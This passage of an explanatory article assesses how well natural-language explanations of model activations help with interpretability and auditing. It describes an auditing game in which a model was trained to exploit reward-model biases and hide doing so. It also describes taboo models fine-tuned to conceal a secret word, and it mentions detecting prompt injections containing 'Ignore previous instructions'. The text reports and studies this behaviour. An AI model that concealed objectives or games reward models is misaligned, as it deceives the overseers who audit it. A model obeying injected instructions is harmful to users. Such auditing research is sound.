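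People who see activating examples along with a description can learn the pattern from the examples and ignore the description. The participants in the photograph experiment reached 92% with no description. D could therefore appear to support accurate predictions if it came with nine good examples. Researchers can avoid this by hiding the examples, or by measuring how much better people predict with the description and examples than with the examples alone.

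The order of presentation matters too. One expert in the *DECODE* study read summaries of the explanations before the activating texts, and later overturned three judgments. In one case the summary read "missing", and the expert rejected the explanations because few texts seemed to match. On a closer look, the expert found paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The summary's wording made a good explanation look worse, but a misleading summary could as easily lead a reader to find a pattern that isn't there. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the texts first.

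**Prior knowledge.** People may guess correctly because they know what units tend to respond to. Given one text about a rare programming library and one about the weather, an experienced researcher might pick the one about the library regardless of the description. He et al. reduced other biases by hiding the method names and randomizing the order of the texts, but they didn't include shuffled descriptions, which would have measured this kind of guessing. The photograph experiments did measure it, using a condition without reference images.

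As in detection, an evaluator can raise nearly any description's score by choosing non-activating texts that are very different from the activating ones. This raises B's score from 0.50 to 0.98. Testing only on strongly activating texts raises C's score from 0.80 to 1, because "won't stop" never appears in those texts.

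## Whether explanations help with a practical task

Most people want explanations to help with practical tasks, such as finding faulty training data or uncovering information that a model's outputs conceal, rather than just to predict a unit's activations. An explanation can score well on all the earlier tests and still not help with a given task, so some researchers test explanations on that task directly.

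The usefulness of a set of explanations is then a difference:

U = P(success with the explanations) − P(success with the best alternative at the same cost).

If one auditor solves 60% of cases with explanations and another solves 60% by reading the transcripts, the explanations haven't helped. The time needed to generate and read explanations also matters, because the auditor could have spent it on something else, such as more conversations with the model.

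### True explanations that don't help and false ones that do

Suppose a model gives strange answers whenever the "don't stop" feature is active, and an auditor wants to know what triggers them. If the auditor already has a prompt that contains "please don't stop" and produced a strange answer, an explanation that mentions "don't stop" is accurate but only repeats the prompt.

Descriptions become useful when the auditor has to find an activating prompt. If 100 of 10,000 sequences are activating, testing random sequences takes about 100 tries on average. Testing only sequences that fit a description takes about 1/precision tries. That is 1 try for A ("stop after don't or won't") and C ("stop after don't"), 4 for B ("the word stop") and 80 for D ("common words in everyday writing"). C does as well as A because the auditor needs only one activating sequence.

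False descriptions do little harm in this task. Suppose an explainer offers A and four completely wrong descriptions in random order. An auditor who tests one text for each will find a trigger after three tries on average, so a list that is 80% false still saves about 97 tries. The saving depends on having an easy and conclusive check, because without one the auditor has to guess which description is right.

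Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations were wrong about many details, but they repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. The false details did no harm because the researchers could check their guess against the training data. But a single success without a comparison group can't show how much longer the search would have taken without the NLA.

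### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a proper comparison in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the target on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending a visit to the doctor. The researchers then trained the target to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

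The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the target's training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on generic text that didn't include the synthetic documents.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports. To win, a report had to show that the target knew its reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon, which took more than noticing the chocolate. A report could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding the training documents, or citing internal evidence that the target labeled its own behavior as reward-model bias. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, then left it unchanged for all runs.

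Anthropic gives the win rates without training data, which are in the first row.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining corpus only | No benefit, because search alone did well | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining and all later training data | More wins | No reliable improvement |

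In a typical win without training data, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. A label like "chocolate in recipes" may be accurate, but it only repeats what the agent could already see in the answer. In earlier work on the same game, SAEs helped agents win only when their training data included the synthetic documents.

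The second row shows how much the explanations' usefulness depends on what else the agents can use. Agents with only the pretraining corpus often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the NLA did little more than distract them. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault lay in later training and mostly searched there. The same explanations improved results by at least 9 percentage points in one condition but not in another. They also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found.

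The comparison doesn't hold compute constant. Training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and each explanation is about 500 tokens long. An auditor without an NLA could use that compute for more runs. If a single run wins 3% of the time, at least one of five independent runs wins 14% of the time, about as often as one run with an NLA. However, someone would have to pick out the winning report, and if the true rate without an NLA is close to zero, extra runs won't help. They did help in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier project on the same game, where one agent won 13% of the time and many agents with pooled findings won 42%. Those agents had different tools, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the NLA results.

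### Recovering a concealed word

Explanations are simpler to test when the model has a secret word, because anyone can check whether an explanation contains it. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve "taboo" models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word but never say it. There is one model for each combination of four base models and three secret words, "moon", "ship" and "snow". The researchers used public NLAs made for the base models and didn't retrain them.

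The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, depending on the base model, and another taboo model's word at less than 2%. The NLAs could rarely have copied the secret word, because it appeared in only 3 of the 384 transcripts.

Reading an explanation for every token takes a lot of work, so Torrielli and colleagues also tested ways to choose which positions to read. A simple rule based on the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message, worked better than most signals from inside the model. An auditor who read only the 5% of positions this rule ranked highest found a relevant explanation in 96% as many taboo transcripts as an auditor who read every position. With randomly chosen positions, the figure was 59%.

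Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested 20 secret words per base model, using prompts unrelated to the secret. They subtracted the base model's activation from the taboo model's activation on the same token and had the NLA describe the difference. The best positions were mostly before the user's message, so an auditor could often recover the word without designing a prompt or having the model write anything. But the NLA often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whatever the secret was, so an auditor testing the "book" model would seem to have succeeded. Comparing explanations across taboo models exposes these stock guesses, much as a shuffled explanation does in detection.

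These experiments show that the word can be read from the activations, but not that this is the best way to find it. Taboo models give hints when asked, so an auditor could also ask for hints and may well guess the word from them.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared methods on a harder problem. An agent had to work out what three models had learned from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent averaged 1.80 when it could only send the models up to five prompts, 2.67 with NLA explanations, and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, a method that needs no training. The NLA's explanations usually opened with a genre, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent took the recurring genre labels as the main finding, and although such labels can be accurate, they didn't help it work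 out what the models had learned.

### Restating the text

A more general objection is that any method that describes activations might recover the surrounding text and paraphrase it, because an activation contains a lot of information about that text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls this text inversion. For example, if a model is about to reconsider a step in modular arithmetic, anyone who had read the previous sentence of the text could have guessed that "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic", even though this sounds like a report of its internal state.

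The obvious baseline is a language model that reads the text and has no access to the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this baseline on six sets of questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate describers, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text. They also trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the rebuilt text. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B:

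| What the answering model receives | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Activations of all tokens, after training to read them (a method called LIT) | 0.64 |
| One token's activation, without such training (Patchscopes) | 0.38 |
| The original text and no activations | 0.64 |
| Text rebuilt from the activations of all tokens | 0.64 |

Because the scores match, these questions can't establish whether LIT restates the text or reads something deeper. Li and colleagues also tested describers with knowledge that the target lacked. The answers often reflected the describer's knowledge rather than the target's.

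Jakkli and colleagues tested activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, on tasks designed so that restating the text doesn't help. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives a fuller account of the project. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle kept producing the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369. In another test, the model solved problems with and without a key piece of information, and the researchers picked out phrases that appeared in both solutions. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on a phrase with and without the information.

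The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to change its approach. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, but this fell to about 5% after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. When they edited the earlier reasoning so that the model changed its approach for a different reason, every correct new answer from the oracle repeated a keyword from just before the point it was reading.

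The best of several good replies comes from the taboo models, where Torrielli and colleagues could compare positions with exactly the same text for all three secrets. The explanations named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of these positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't produce three different answers from one text. The describer came from the base model, so it couldn't have known the word from its own weights either. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that oracles can recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning has put into a model and that don't appear in the input. Even Jakkli and colleagues found one clear success of this kind. When they steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader of the output could.

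Another response is to change how describers are trained. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on questions that they can't answer by restating nearby text. This led to modest but significant reductions in vagueness and false claims.

A weaker reply, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, is that an NLA can't copy its whole input because the explanation is shorter than the inputs used in training. But it could still restate the nearby part, and they did find explanations that quoted sentences from the input.

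The objection affects some uses of NLAs more than others. Torrielli and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. Explanations from inside the attacker's text described an injected instruction 13 to 66 times more often than explanations from elsewhere in the same message. But they did this best when the attack contained phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", which a reader of the text would also notice.

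The same doubt applies to evaluation awareness, where a model suspects that it is being tested. According to Anthropic, NLA explanations showed signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. However, the benchmark's problems have a recognizable format, so a reader with only the text might identify it too. In a control set of 50 coding transcripts, the explanations showed signs of awareness in two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Steering provides stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards evaluation awareness, the NLA's measure of it rose on all six evaluations tested, including some where the model never voiced suspicion.

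In the auditing game, the describer's own knowledge is a more likely confound than the text. The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study, and it might have mentioned reward-model bias without reading it from the activation. Jakkli and colleagues similarly found that, with Chinese models that avoid censored topics, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because training it to answer questions had weakened the censorship. An auditor may not care where a correct hint comes from, but if the activations aren't needed, fine-tuning a copy of the target to be more talkative might work as well and cost less. Running the describer without activations would help show whether they are needed, and Jakkli and colleagues recommend making this a standard check.

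### Vague hints and easy tasks

How much a vague description hurts performance on a task depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose an auditor has to say what activates the "don't stop" feature, using only one of the four descriptions. In the first column below, the auditor chooses between the right answer and three unrelated ones, such as "French recipes". In the second, all four options involve "stop", for example "stop after please". In the last two, the auditor writes an answer, and the grader either requires both "don't" and "won't" or accepts anything about stopping.

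| Description | Unrelated options | Similar options | Written answer, strict grader | Written answer, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (broad) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| C (narrow) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D (vague) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

With unrelated options or a lenient grader, B scores as well as A, and so would an even vaguer phrase such as "language related to stopping". If the auditor could get a perfect score by reading a few activating texts, the usefulness of all four descriptions would be zero or less.

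A language model judged 49% of activation oracles' answers on one set of reasoning problems to be vague or generic. But the oracles got 66% right on a multiple-choice test about why a model was changing its approach, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words. With options to choose from, a vague impression may have been enough. The test also had only 15 questions, so the gap was about three answers.

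A vague hint can still be valuable, though. In the auditing game, "something to do with reward models" would be enough for an agent that could search the pretraining corpus, because it could find the details there. A more exact explanation would add little.

### Lenient graders, leaked answers and weak baselines

A lenient grader can make almost any explanation look relevant. One dataset used by Torrielli and colleagues contains attacks on a model meant to guard an access code. The grader judged whether each explanation described the model as following an instruction from the input. It marked between 68% and 86% of explanations as doing so, partly because descriptions of a model obeying its original instructions also seemed to qualify. The rate was lower in transcripts where the attack had succeeded than in the others.

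Counting the best of many attempts has a similar effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of 50 explanations does. If the grader wrongly accepted 1% of explanations, independently of each other, this rule would flag 39% of transcripts with no awareness. The low rates on ordinary conversations show that real errors are much rarer, but the measure would be hard to interpret without these conversations as controls.

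In the auditing game, the researchers added the rule that gives credit for internal evidence because they thought an earlier grader undervalued such evidence. The change is reasonable and also applies to SAE evidence, but it probably helped the NLA most.

Answers can leak through the choice of auditor, the question or the setup. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the published auditing game. In their tests of activation oracles, rewording a question moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" suggests an answer, unlike "Why did the assistant answer with this?" NLAs avoid leaks through question wording because their prompt is always the same.

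The choice of layer for the NLA in the auditing game is a subtler leak. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer often mentioned the target's individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use, so the 12% to 15% win rate may be optimistic for a real audit.

Finally, a method can look useful because its competitors are poor. In the test by Li and colleagues, LIT beat Patchscopes by 0.64 to 0.38, even though Patchscopes got credit if the right answer appeared in any of its many outputs. A model that simply read the text did just as well as LIT, but someone who compared only LIT and Patchscopes would conclude that training a describer was well worth the effort.
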